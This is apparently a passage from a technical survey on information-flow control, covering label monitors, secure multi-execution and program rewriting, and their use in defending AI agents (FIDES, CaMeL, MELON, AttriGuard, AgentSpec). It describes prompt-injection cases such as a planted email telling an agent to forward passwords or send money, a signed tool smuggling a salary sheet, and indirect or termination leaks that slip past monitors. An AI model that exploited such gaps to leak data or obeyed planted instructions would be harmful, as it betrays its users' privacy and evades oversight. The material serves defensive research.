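### A leak through a temporary variable

This simple monitor is not sound either. Russo and Sabelfeld show why with a program that passes the secret through a temporary variable. Here is a version that sends the result at the end:

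```
x := 1
temp := 0
if h = 1 then temp := 1
if temp ≠ 1 then x := 0
send(x)
```

| Step | h = 0 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `x := 1` | x = 1, low | x = 1, low |
| `temp := 0` | temp = 0, low | temp = 0, low |
| `if h = 1 then temp := 1` | skipped, temp stays 0 and low | temp = 1, high |
| `if temp ≠ 1 then x := 0` | x = 0, low | skipped, x stays 1 and low |
| `send(x)` | sends 0 | sends 1 |

The monitor allows both runs, and the email equals h. When h = 1, the monitor correctly marks `temp` as high, but the program then skips the assignment to x, so the label of x does not change. When h = 0, the program skips the assignment to `temp`, so `temp` stays low and the monitor treats the second branch as harmless. In each run, the monitor misses the effect of the branch the program does not take.

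The problem arises because the monitor lets labels change during the run. Such *flow-sensitive* monitors are useful because programs reuse variables. After `h := 0`, for example, h no longer contains a secret, so branching on it reveals nothing. If each variable keeps its initial label, a monitor can stop any assignment to a low variable in a high branch. Russo and Sabelfeld recall their earlier result that a monitor with fixed labels can be sound and still accept more than the standard static analysis for fixed labels.

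### The impossibility theorem

Russo and Sabelfeld prove that no flow-sensitive monitor can have all four of these properties:

1. It does not look ahead, so its treatment of a command does not depend on the commands that come later.
2. It does not look aside, so its treatment of a branch does not depend on the code in the branch not taken.
3. It is sound, in a sense that ignores what an outsider learns when a run stops producing output.
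4. It leaves unchanged every program that a standard flow-sensitive static analysis, due to Hunt and Sands, accepts.

The fourth property is weaker than transparency, because the static analysis itself rejects some harmless programs.

The proof compares the leaking program with two harmless ones. Replacing `x := 0` with a command that does nothing gives a program that always sends 1. Replacing `temp := 1` instead gives a program that always sends 0. The static analysis accepts both, so by the fourth property the monitor must let both run.

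When h = 1, the leaking program differs from the one that always sends 1 only in a branch that neither takes. A monitor that doesn't examine untaken branches treats the two programs alike, so it lets the leaking program send 1. When h = 0, the same argument applies to the program that always sends 0, so the monitor lets the leaking program send 0. The monitor is therefore not sound. This also holds for richer programming languages, because they can express the same counterexample.

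The theorem also helped Russo and Sabelfeld find an error in a 1995 paper by Ørbæk, whose rules for tracking untrusted data accepted a program of this form.

### Hybrid monitors

A *hybrid monitor* lacks the second property. When the program branches on a high value, the monitor scans the branch not taken and lists the variables that branch could have changed. At the end of the `if`, it marks those variables as high.

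In the example with `h = 0`, the monitor finds `temp := 1` in the skipped branch and marks `temp` as high. The second condition is then high, so `x` becomes high and the monitor stops the send. With `h = 1`, `temp` is high because `temp := 1` runs, and the monitor finds `x := 0` in the skipped branch of the second conditional. It again marks `x` as high and stops the send.

Russo and Sabelfeld prove that hybrid monitors of this kind are sound in the same sense and accept every program that the static analysis accepts. They also accept some runs of programs that the analysis rejects. For example, suppose l is low, and a program sends h if l = 1 and sends 1 otherwise. The static analysis rejects the program, but the monitor lets it run when l = 0.

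The scan needs the program's code, so a hybrid monitor is not an execution monitor in Schneider's sense. The scan can also be slow if the code only becomes available during the run, as with scripts on a web page. Russo and Sabelfeld note that analyzing such code on the fly often adds more overhead than light monitoring.

Their monitors can also suppress a forbidden send or replace its content with a default value. A default value is safe only if the branch label is low. Suppose a program runs `if h = 1 then send(1)`. If the monitor sends a default message instead, the outsider receives a message only when h = 1. Suppressing the send avoids this leak, since no message arrives whatever the value of h.

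### No-sensitive-upgrade

A monitor without access to the code can regain soundness by being stricter. *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) uses a rule now known as *no-sensitive-upgrade*, which appeared earlier in work by Zdancewic. The monitor stops the run if the program tries to assign to a low variable while the branch label is high. A branch on a secret therefore cannot cause a low variable to become high in one run and stay low in another.

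The rule also stops harmless programs. This one is adapted from Austin and Flanagan's *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2010):

```
y := 0
if h = 1 then y := 1
send(1)
```

The program always sends 1 and never uses y again. But when h = 1, the monitor stops it at the assignment to y.

Their 2010 paper relaxes the rule. The monitor allows the assignment but gives the variable a third label, *partially leaked*, because the variable may still be low in another run. It stops the program only if the program later uses the variable in a sensitive way, such as branching on it. This *permissive-upgrade* rule lets the program above finish. If a program needs to branch on such a variable, a developer can add an earlier command that marks the variable as high in every run. The system can also infer where to put these commands from where test runs get stuck.

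Fenton proposed another approach in 1974. His monitor skips an assignment to a low variable in a high branch and lets the program continue. This prevents the leak, but the program may compute the wrong result. The table compares the approaches on the program with the temporary variable.

| Monitor | h = 0 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple label monitor | sends 0 | sends 1 |
| Hybrid monitor | stops at `send(x)` | stops at `send(x)` |
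| No-sensitive-upgrade | sends 0 | stops at `temp := 1` |
| Permissive-upgrade | sends 0 | stops at the second `if` |
| Fenton's monitor | sends 0 | sends 0 |

### What an outsider learns when a run stops

Under no-sensitive-upgrade, the outsider receives 0 when h = 0 and nothing when h = 1, so an outsider who receives nothing can infer that h = 1. The rule even creates a leak in the harmless program above. Without a monitor, that program always sends 1, but under the rule it sends nothing when h = 1.

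The soundness proofs for these monitors therefore use a weaker policy, *termination-insensitive noninterference*. In its simplest form, it requires that

for all t and t′ in S that both finish, low-in(t) = low-in(t′) implies low-out(t) = low-out(t′).

A run that the monitor stops counts as one that does not finish. This form of noninterference is too weak for programs that send messages as they run, because such a program could send the whole secret and then run forever. Russo and Sabelfeld prove a stronger version, which requires two runs with the same low inputs to produce the same sequence of low outputs, except that one run may stop producing them earlier than the other.

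Even the stronger version allows some leaks. Suppose a program counts upward from 0, sends each number, and enters an endless loop when the number equals a secret PIN. For any two PINs, the shorter list of messages is the beginning of the longer one, so the program complies. But the last number the outsider receives is the PIN. Leaking a four-digit PIN this way takes at most 10,000 messages, while leaking a randomly chosen 128-bit key would take too many to be practical. Russo and Sabelfeld cite a result that, under the stronger version, an attacker can't learn a secret in time polynomial in its length.

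They accept this weakness because termination is hard to track in practice. Even in a language that rules out endless loops, a program may end abnormally, for instance by running out of memory for nested function calls.

### FIDES

Label tracking is harder for an AI agent because a language model has no assignments or branches for a monitor to follow. Any part of the model's response may depend on anything in its context. *FIDES*, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore gives each response the combined label of everything the model received. If a model reads the private calendar entry directly, every email it then writes is labeled high, including agent A's.

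FIDES attaches labels to messages, tool calls, their arguments and results, and stored variables. Each label has an integrity part, which records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality part, which can be a set of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dana another, only Ben and Cem may read a text that combines the two documents. Before a tool sends data, FIDES can check that every recipient is a permitted reader.

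To keep the model's context from becoming high or untrusted too early, FIDES hides some tool results. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. The model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model asks a second, isolated model to summarize the variable. The second model has no tools, and FIDES stores its summary in a new variable.
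3. The model calls the messaging tool with the name of the new variable. FIDES inserts the summary, checks its label and sends the message if the policy allows it.

Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Take the steps of one run, and let g be their combined effect on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ contain the same low data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also contain the same low data.

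The definition compares the effects of the same steps under different secrets, so it ignores what an outsider learns from which steps the agent took. Agent B satisfies the definition. B takes the step "send m0" when h = 0 and "send m1" when h = 1. Each step has the same visible effect whatever the calendar contains, but the choice between them reveals h.

FIDES can still block agent B, because a model that has read h produces only high text. But if m0 and m1 are already stored in low variables, the model can read h and then send one variable or the other depending on h. A policy that checks only the label of the message text allows this.

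Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who observes the sequence of tool calls may infer limited information from the agent's decisions. They argue full noninterference would be too restrictive because it would essentially forbid calls that may write low data after any call that may read high data. For the calendar assistant, that rule would be "no email after a private read". Their model also leaves out timing and network packet lengths, and it treats the language model as deterministic.

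FIDES also lets a designer relax the labels. The designer can restrict the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer, and a policy may release such answers because they contain at most one bit. This limits the damage from a planted instruction, but a single answer could still reveal the calendar assistant's entire secret, which is one bit.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework. This version also labels every piece of content for integrity and confidentiality.

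### CaMeL

In *CaMeL* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), one language model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter runs. A second model extracts values from untrusted data but can't call tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the interpreter tags each value with *capabilities* that record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a Python policy checks the arguments' capabilities and allows or denies the call.

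Because the plan is an ordinary program, the interpreter can observe its assignments and branches. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), the CaMeL paper analyzes three indirect leaks. A plan may leak private data by making an external request only when a condition on that data holds, an error may change which later actions an outsider observes, and a program with a clock may reveal a secret through timing. CaMeL's strict mode addresses the first two by also tracking how values depend on branches. The interpreter addresses the third by providing no clock.

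Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that this tracking still misses the leak through a temporary variable. In their example, a plan emails an attacker if the variable `rich` is true. When the user's bank balance is above a threshold, the plan skips the branch that would set `rich` to false. CaMeL raises labels only in the branch the plan takes, so `rich` remains public and the email goes out.

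They also found that CaMeL makes the termination leak worse. If a plan fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter prompts the model to try again. Whether the policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop does not track that dependence. Each attempt reveals at most one bit this way, but an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts can extract a whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this leak, but without a formal guarantee.

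CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to those for label monitors, and its creators call formalization a "crucial direction" for further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose errors and dynamic types make strong guarantees hard to prove, and recommends a language designed for security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, but it misses the same dependencies and leaves sound tracking to future work.

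Separating the plan from the data also limits what an agent can do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the approach fails when the untrusted data specifies which actions to take, such as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a document.

### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, *LLMbda*, and proved that every program in it satisfies a form of termination-insensitive noninterference. The theorem also covers programs in which a language model writes code and the agent runs it. The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs.

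In LLMbda, the conversation with the model has a label, like a variable. One example program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for the value of x. The interpreter stops the run at the second instruction, because that instruction would add to a low conversation from a high branch. This is the no-sensitive-upgrade rule applied to a conversation. A program can also open a separate copy of the conversation, use it for private data and then discard it.

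Language models respond at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. For each value of the secret, let μ give the probability of each low result. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the run never finishes. Two such functions μ₀ and μ₁ are *compatible* if there is a function ω with

μ₀(r) ≤ ω(r) and μ₁(r) ≤ ω(r) for every result r, and a total of at most 1.

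Two functions are compatible if some way of completing their unfinished runs would make them equal. By the theorem, any two inputs that differ only in high data give compatible results.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose whether to send m0 or m1, and the interpreter stops every run that would send m1 when h = 1.

| | Sends m0 | Sends m1 | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
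| h = 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

These results are compatible, because ω can give each message a probability of 50%. Agent Q fails the test. It sends m1 in 10% of runs when h = 0 and in 90% when h = 1, so ω would have to give each message a probability of at least 90%, for a total of at least 180%.

How much can still leak depends on how often runs fail to finish. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between μ₀ and μ₁, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the table, both numbers are 25%. If every run finishes, the two distributions are identical.

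Repeated attempts can leak information, so their own agent first tests its plan in an artificial copy of its environment. It revises the plan there until it works, and only then runs it on real data.

The theorem assumes that all data sources are part of the program, but a real agent interacts with outside services. It also assumes that the tools' developer labels data correctly and checks labels before anything leaves the system. If a tool returns the private calendar entry with a low label, the interpreter will let the agent email it to anyone.

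## What can be enforced by running the program more than once or rewriting it?

Label tracking stops some harmless runs because the monitor can't determine what the target would have done with a different secret. A mechanism that can start a second copy of the target can test this. It can also withhold the secret from the copy that sends the low outputs, which makes that test unnecessary.

### Secure multi-execution

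Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed running one copy of the target for each secrecy level. With two levels, there is a low copy and a high copy, which follow these rules:

- Only the low copy produces low outputs, and only the high copy produces high outputs. The mechanism discards all others.
- When the target reads a high input, the high copy gets the real value and the low copy gets a fixed default value.
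- When the target reads a low input, the low copy reads it, and the high copy waits and reuses the same value.

The last rule matters when reading an input has an effect. If a program asks the user "Are you sure?", the user should have to answer only once.

For the calendar assistant, the secret bit h is a high input and the email is a low output. If the default value is 0, the low copy behaves as if h = 0 in every run.

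| Agent | Normal email when h = 0 | Normal email when h = 1 | Email under secure multi-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | m0 | m0 | m0 |
| B | m0 | m1 | m0 |
| C | m1 | m1 | m1 |

The outsider receives the usual emails from A and C and learns nothing from B. No monitor of a single run can achieve this, because B and C have the same trace when h = 1. Their low copies differ, since B's sends m0 and C's sends m1, and the mechanism works without determining whether B leaks.

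The repair can still confuse B's user. When h = 1, the high copy tries to offer Wednesday and may note this in the user's private diary, but the outsider was offered Tuesday. Devriese and Piessens suggest warning the user when the high copy would have sent something different. The warning depends on h, so the outsider must not see it.

A leaking target can also get stuck. Suppose an agent looks up public train times only when h = 1. The low copy never looks them up, so the high copy waits forever for the low copy to read them.

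Devriese and Piessens proved two theorems for a small deterministic language. First, if the scheduler always gives priority to the low copy, every program satisfies a form of noninterference that covers timing as well as termination. After any number of steps, two runs with the same low inputs have produced the same low outputs. Second, a program that already satisfies termination-sensitive noninterference produces the same outputs on every channel as in its normal run, provided that run ends. This condition is necessary because if a program sends one high output and then loops forever, its low copy never finishes, so its high copy never starts and the output is never sent.

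They also tested the method in Mozilla's JavaScript engine. On seven standard benchmarks, running the two copies one after the other at least doubled the running time. Running them in parallel on two processor cores increased the time by 2–25% and memory use by 50–100%. A program that spent much of its time on input and output ran faster, because the two copies could wait for different channels at the same time.

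### Which policies can extra runs enforce?

Ngo and colleagues asked the same question about policies in general. Their mechanism treats the target as a *black box*. It can change the target's inputs and outputs and run more copies on inputs of its choice, but it cannot inspect the code. It must respond to each input before the next one arrives, so it cannot hold back actions indefinitely as an edit automaton can.

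The target in this model is deterministic and produces one output for each input in finite time. For example, a program that outputs the running total of its inputs turns the input sequence 1, 2, 3 into the output sequence 1, 3, 6. An *observation* is a finite set of such input-output pairs of sequences.

In these terms, noninterference is 2-safety, while "no send after a file read" is 1-safety because one pair can show a violation. To enforce noninterference, the mechanism needs information about how the target behaves on other inputs, and infinitely many input sequences may have the same low inputs as the current one.

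Ngo and colleagues solve this with a *test generator*, a function that gives a finite set of other input sequences to try. For noninterference, one sequence is enough. Besides running the target on the current input sequence I, the mechanism runs it on low(I), which is I with the high inputs removed.

This finds every leaking program. Suppose I and I′ have the same low inputs, but the target's low outputs on them differ. Then low(I) and low(I′) are the same sequence, and the target's low outputs on that sequence cannot match its low outputs on both I and I′. The mechanism therefore detects a violation on at least one of the two, without comparing them with each other.

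The mechanism becomes secure multi-execution if it replaces high inputs with default values instead of removing them. For agent B with h = 1, it compares m1 with m0, the email for h = 0, and sends m0.

The designer can also let the low copy keep some private information. In the purpose policy of Pandey and colleagues, the assistant may use the fact that a slot is busy but not the reason, so the low copy can receive the real calendar with every reason replaced by "busy". It then offers only free slots, which it could not do with an empty calendar. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* also extends the original method to allow the controlled release of secrets.

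### Correcting outputs consistently

A mechanism that corrects each run separately can fail for some policies. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires opposite outputs for opposite inputs. If the inputs are 0 and 1, a target that always outputs 0 violates this policy.

| Input | Target's output | Output if the mechanism corrects both runs | Output if it corrects only the run on 1 |
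|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On either input, the mechanism detects that the target also outputs 0 on the opposite input and changes the current output to 1, so the two outputs are still equal. To avoid this, the mechanism puts the input sequences in a fixed order and compares the target's output on each sequence only with the corrected outputs for earlier sequences.

This idea leads to a general theorem. A *hypersafety* policy is one whose every violation shows up in some finite set of finite traces, however large. Ngo and colleagues call such a policy *testable* if an algorithm can decide, for any observation, whether a compliant program could have produced it. They prove that a black-box mechanism can soundly and transparently enforce every testable hypersafety policy that at least one program satisfies. After each new input, their mechanism does the following:

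1. It computes its own corrected outputs on all earlier sequences in the fixed order.
2. It runs the target on the current sequence and adds the result to the observation.
3. If a compliant program could have produced the whole observation, it releases the target's output. Otherwise, it tries other outputs until it finds one that a compliant program could have produced.

The search in step 3 always succeeds because some compliant program fits the observation up to that point, and that program's next output is allowed. If the target itself complies, the mechanism never changes anything.

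The general construction is far too slow for practical use because the number of earlier sequences grows quickly. Ngo and colleagues therefore think practical enforcement depends on an efficient test generator. They found one for noninterference, but none for the policy against revealing all k shares of a secret.

### Limits of the black-box approach

Ngo and colleagues also prove that black-box mechanisms can enforce only hypersafety policies. If a program C violates the policy, the mechanism must change C's output on some finite input sequence. By then, it has observed only finitely many finite runs of C, and it would make the same change to any other program with those runs. A transparent mechanism doesn't change the output of compliant programs, so every program with those runs violates the policy, as hypersafety requires.

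Black-box mechanisms cannot even enforce all hypersafety policies. Suppose a target may output only programs that halt. An algorithm can list all halting programs by running every program a few steps at a time. But the mechanism must decide whether a particular program halts before releasing it, which no algorithm can do in general. Ngo and colleagues suspect that black-box mechanisms can enforce exactly the testable policies, but they did not prove it.

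The positive theorem also depends on the model. If the target acts at random, two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. If the target can run forever on a single input, the mechanism may wait forever for a copy to finish. The mechanism must also be able to run the copies in isolation, so that its tests don't affect the outside world.

### Rewriting the program

Instead of running extra copies, a mechanism can change the target's code before the run. Hamlen and colleagues model this as a computable function R that turns any program M into a program R(M). R enforces a policy if

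- R(M) complies for every program M, and
- R(M) is equivalent to M whenever M complies.

These conditions correspond to soundness and transparency. The designer chooses what counts as equivalent, for instance that both programs produce the same outputs.

Their main example is the *secret-file policy*. A directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and untrusted programs can request a list of the directory's contents. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would without the file.

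Deciding whether a program complies is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. No procedure halts on exactly the programs that violate the policy, so the policy lies outside Viswanathan's class. A rewriter can still enforce it without determining whether the program complies, by changing the program so that every listing it receives omits the secret file. This change prevents the program from reacting to the file, and it doesn't affect the behavior of a program that already ignored it.

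A monitor that simulated the program with and without the file would have a harder task. Hamlen and colleagues point out that two runs can be equivalent overall without matching step by step, so the monitor might have to pause indefinitely before it could tell whether they differ. Ngo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the program answers every input in finite time.

A rewriter could replace the calendar assistant's read of the private entry with the constant 0. The outsider would then receive the same emails as under secure multi-execution, but the assistant could no longer use the entry at all, even to write private interview notes for its user. Secure multi-execution preserves this use because the high copy still gets the real entry. Barthe, Crespo and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation* by rewriting a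 program so that it carries out secure multi-execution itself.

Hamlen and colleagues prove that no rewriter can enforce the policy "the program halts on at least one input" if equivalent programs must halt on the same inputs. Such a rewriter R could be used to decide whether an arbitrary program M halts on at least one input, which no algorithm can do. From M, we can construct a program M′ that takes a number i and an input s, and halts exactly when M halts on s within i steps. R(M′) must satisfy the policy, so it halts on some pair (i, s), which a systematic search can find. If M halts on at least one input, M′ already satisfies the policy, so R(M′) is equivalent to M′ and M must halt on s within i steps. Running M on s for i steps would therefore show whether M halts on at least one input.

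The software around a language model can change what the model receives, even though the model has no readable source code to rewrite like this. In *SecureClaw* (2026), the agent handles reference numbers in place of sensitive text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can have a trusted model summarize a secret contract. The user sees the summary, but the agent sees only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", even if it asks for the summary's length. As with the secret file, nobody has to judge whether the agent would have misused the information.

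### Detecting a leak after the fact

HyperLTL is a temporal logic whose formulas can refer to several runs at once, so it can express noninterference. A monitor for such formulas stores the traces of past runs and compares each new trace with them, but comparing runs does not by itself prevent leaks.

Suppose agent B runs once with h = 0 and later with h = 1. The monitor can report the leak only once it has both traces, and by then the outsider has both emails. If the monitor held back the second email until after the comparison, the missing email would still reveal that h has changed. If h = 1 in every run, the monitor never finds a violation, although an outsider who knows how B works learns h from the first email. Secure multi-execution creates the comparison run itself, so it does not depend on which runs occur.

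Running a second copy of the program isn't sufficient either. Devriese and Piessens discuss TightLip, a Linux system that starts a "doppelganger" of any process that opens a confidential file. The doppelganger gets a version of the file without the secrets, and TightLip compares the two processes' requests to the operating system. But the original process, which has access to the secrets, still produces the output. After the first difference, comparing requests is no longer meaningful, and TightLip has to use cruder measures such as killing the process.

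### Running an agent's tools in separate copies

Random choices are less of a problem for secure multi-execution than for mechanisms that compare runs, which could wrongly classify the coin-tossing agent R as leaking. Under secure multi-execution, R's low copy tosses its own coin, and the outsider's email has the same probabilities for both values of h. Devriese and Piessens saw no fundamental obstacle to covering random programs but left the proof to later work.

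Two copies of a program must not both make a tool call that has lasting effects, such as sending an email or making a payment. Most tool calls also return a result. Devriese and Piessens treat an action with both an effect and a result as an input, so one copy performs it and the other reuses the result.

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, apply this approach to the tools an agent calls, but not to the language model. The tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents access to outside software. A publisher's digital signature shows where a tool came from but not what it does. In one of their attacks, a signed text-recognition tool stores a salary sheet from one call, then in a later call adds it to an invoice that the tool is allowed to send to an outside service. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts where tools may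 send data, blocked direct transfers to a forbidden address but missed this attack in every trial.

Their defense, *germline execution*, starts each copy from a clean process that has never held user data. Suppose a call involves both an invoice and a salary sheet, but the outside service is allowed to receive only the invoice.

1. The first copy receives the invoice and an empty salary sheet. Its request goes to the service, and the system records the reply.
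2. The second copy receives both documents. If it makes the same request, it gets the recorded reply. If it makes a different one, it gets a placeholder. Neither request leaves the system.
3. The second copy returns its result to the agent, which may see both documents. The system then discards this copy, as it did the first.

Aun and colleagues prove that what each destination receives does not depend on the contents of documents it is not allowed to see. If the tool makes random choices, the probabilities of its requests do not depend on those contents either. They assume that the copies are properly isolated and the labels are correct, and they do not cover timing.

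The system must decide which copies to run before any of them reads the documents. If it started the first copy only when the second tried to contact the service, a malicious tool could make contact only when the salary sheet contained a certain value, and the arrival of a request would reveal one bit. Aun and colleagues prove that when the copies must be chosen in advance, no sound and transparent black-box mechanism can use fewer than theirs. In most calls they tested, all recipients could see the same data, so one copy was enough, and these calls took 10–49 milliseconds. The researchers detected no forbidden disclosure in 153 attack runs, while the other defenses they tested leaked in 5.9–74.5% of runs.

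This does not stop agent B. The theorem treats the arguments of a tool call as public, so if the language model has read h and chooses between m0 and m1 itself, the tool receives a choice that already contains the secret. Preventing this would require a second copy of the model that never sees h, so each secrecy level would need an additional model run.

### MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, rerun the language model itself, but to detect prompt injection and not leaks. Their idea is that a hijacked agent follows the planted instructions whatever the user asked for. Before each tool call, MELON does the following:

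1. It keeps the tool results that the agent has received so far but replaces the user's task with a neutral one, such as summarizing the content and executing any instructions in it.
2. It asks the model for its next action and stores any tool calls it proposes, without carrying them out.
3. It compares the agent's actual tool call with all the stored ones and stops the agent if any of them is similar enough.

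Suppose a user wants a summary of new emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward passwords to an attacker. If the agent obeys, it proposes the same forwarding call with or without the user's task, and MELON blocks the call. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to Ann, the neutral task doesn't include that request, so the run with that task produces no matching call and MELON allows the email.

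MELON varies the user's task and looks for a similarity, so it does not test for noninterference, which would require varying the secret or untrusted data and looking for a difference. MELON could therefore miss a harmful call that depends on both the task and the planted text.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Ray also used, MELON reduced the average success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 16% to 0.24%. But the agent also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack, 68% instead of 80%. MELON raised false alarms in about 9% of harmless runs. In all of these, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these requests as real security risks, but stopping them still prevents the agent from doing what its user asked. Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73% worked through the agent's text replies, which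 MELON doesn't check.

The second model call at each step roughly doubles the cost. To limit randomness, the tests used a temperature of 0, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely output. Zhu and colleagues also derive an error bound for a version with n different neutral tasks. If the average similarity score is 0.7 for attacks and 0.3 for harmless runs, and the threshold is 0.5, the probability of an error is at most

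exp(−2n × 0.2²),

or about 0.03% for n = 100. This would take 100 additional model calls per step. The bound also requires the scores to be independent, whereas all the reruns use the same model and contain the same planted text.

### Successors to MELON

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a noninterference test. It reruns the agent with the same user task but a weakened version of the untrusted text. For example, a sentence that tells the agent to send a report becomes a neutral description of that request. If the agent no longer proposes the same tool call, AttriGuard blocks the original call. As in the purpose policy, some influence is legitimate, because the agent may use facts from a web page but should not obey its commands.

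At each step, AttriGuard gives the second run the actions the agent has taken so far. Otherwise, small random differences would accumulate until the two runs were no longer comparable. To tolerate harmless differences in wording, it uses another language model when both runs call the same tool with different arguments. That model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. These measures make the comparison practical for agents whose behavior varies randomly between runs, but the result again depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

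He and colleagues considered letting the agent act on the weakened text, much as secure multi-execution uses the low copy's outputs, but rejected this because the rewriting can lose details the agent needs, such as the exact arguments of a call. AttriGuard therefore uses the second run only to check the first.

In tests with four language models, AttriGuard stopped all attacks from a fixed set. It used about twice the usual number of tokens and reduced task completion by about 3%. When attackers knew the defense and could refine their text over many attempts, 6.6% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded, compared with 29.5–82% for other defenses that had done well on the fixed attacks. He et al. state that AttriGuard is "not provably robust".

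*ActGuard* (2026) has the model list plausible next tools with each call it proposes. If the call uses a tool that isn't on the list, ActGuard searches the untrusted text for passages that favor that tool. It can then remove a planted instruction without discarding the rest of the document.

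## What do rule engines for agent tool calls check, and why do they rely on event order?

Defenses that rerun the model need at least one extra model call at each step they check. A *rule engine* avoids these extra calls by checking a single run. It intercepts an agent's tool calls and allows, blocks or changes them according to explicit rules. Some rules limit the arguments of one call, such as the amount of a transfer. Others depend on what the agent did earlier, such as whether it read a private file before it tried to send an email.

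### What the engine receives

A rule engine receives a tool's name and arguments before each call, and the result afterwards. It can record these in a trace, and some engines also look up facts in the systems behind the tools, such as who owns an order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and agent in the trace, but nothing from the model's internal reasoning.

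*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule engine of the same name, built for LangChain. The engine can intervene before an action runs, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes its task.

Raw tool calls are awkward to write rules about because the same file read can arrive as a shell command, a dedicated tool call or one field of a larger request. *VIGIL* therefore converts each call into an event with an action name, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a limited extract of the output. The engine treats any event missing from its list as not having happened. If a rule requires a file to pass validation before use and the list contains no validation, using the file violates the rule. This fails for steps inside an opaque script because they never reach the list.

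### Why the rules depend on order

Label tracking follows a program's assignments and branches, and a language model has none. When the calendar assistant reads its private entry and then writes an email, the engine receives both texts but no intermediate steps that it could label. FIDES and CaMeL address this by changing how the agent handles data.

An engine that leaves the agent unchanged can still keep one label for the whole context. *Tether*, an engine for agents that run shell commands, does this. Write T for the label of the context and σ(f) for the label of file f. With only high and low labels, its main rules are as follows:

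- After the agent reads f, T becomes the higher of T and σ(f).
- After the agent writes to f, σ(f) becomes the higher of σ(f) and T.
- Sending data changes no labels.

None of Tether's actions lowers T, so T is high exactly when the agent has already taken in high data. A rule that blocks every send while T is high therefore blocks the same calls as "no send after a private read". The two values of T correspond to the states `nfr` and `fr` of Schneider's automaton. When the engine can label only the context as a whole, label tracking becomes a rule about the order of events.

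Many rules about event order don't concern secrets. A customer-service agent may have to confirm a caller's identity before it opens an order, or get approval before it issues a refund. In these rules the sequence is the actual requirement, whereas rules about secrets use it as a proxy for a dependence that the engine cannot observe. Both kinds of rule are safety properties, and each bad prefix ends with a tool call that the engine can block.

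### Rules about a single call

The simplest rules don't depend on earlier events. Kekatos and colleagues give three typical examples: deny transfers above a certain amount, allow only the tools on a list, and ask the user before any deletion. They place Progent, a language for limiting an agent's privileges, in this group. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Progent as checking conditions on each tool call and requiring approval before a policy can grant the agent more privileges.

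Such rules miss attacks that can be detected only from the history. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, two runs of a banking agent consist of the same three calls, which read the inbox, fetch past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the agent sends money to a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions. In the other, it sends money to an account number that appears only in a planted email. The final call doesn't show where the agent got the account number.

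An AgentSpec rule names an event, a list of conditions and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family, this rule makes the engine ask the user first.

Published descriptions disagree on whether AgentSpec can check the order of calls. Kekatos and colleagues describe its rules as conditions on the current call, while *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) lists it among systems that constrain order. The language's definition explains both views. Its grammar has only named conditions and negation, with no operator for "before" or "after". But each condition is a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far, so a developer can write one that searches the history, which puts the ordering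 requirement in the Python code rather than in the rule.

Another AgentSpec rule prompts the user to review any Python program that both contacts a website outside an approved list and prints something. The rule does not check whether the printed text came from that website. The engine could analyze the program's variables in this case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more accurate, but consider the simpler check sufficient as an initial safeguard.

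In tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec rules intercepted over 90% of risky programs. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the figure mainly shows that the language can express such rules. When OpenAI's o1 model generated the rules from a sample of the cases, they caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases.

### Rules about earlier calls

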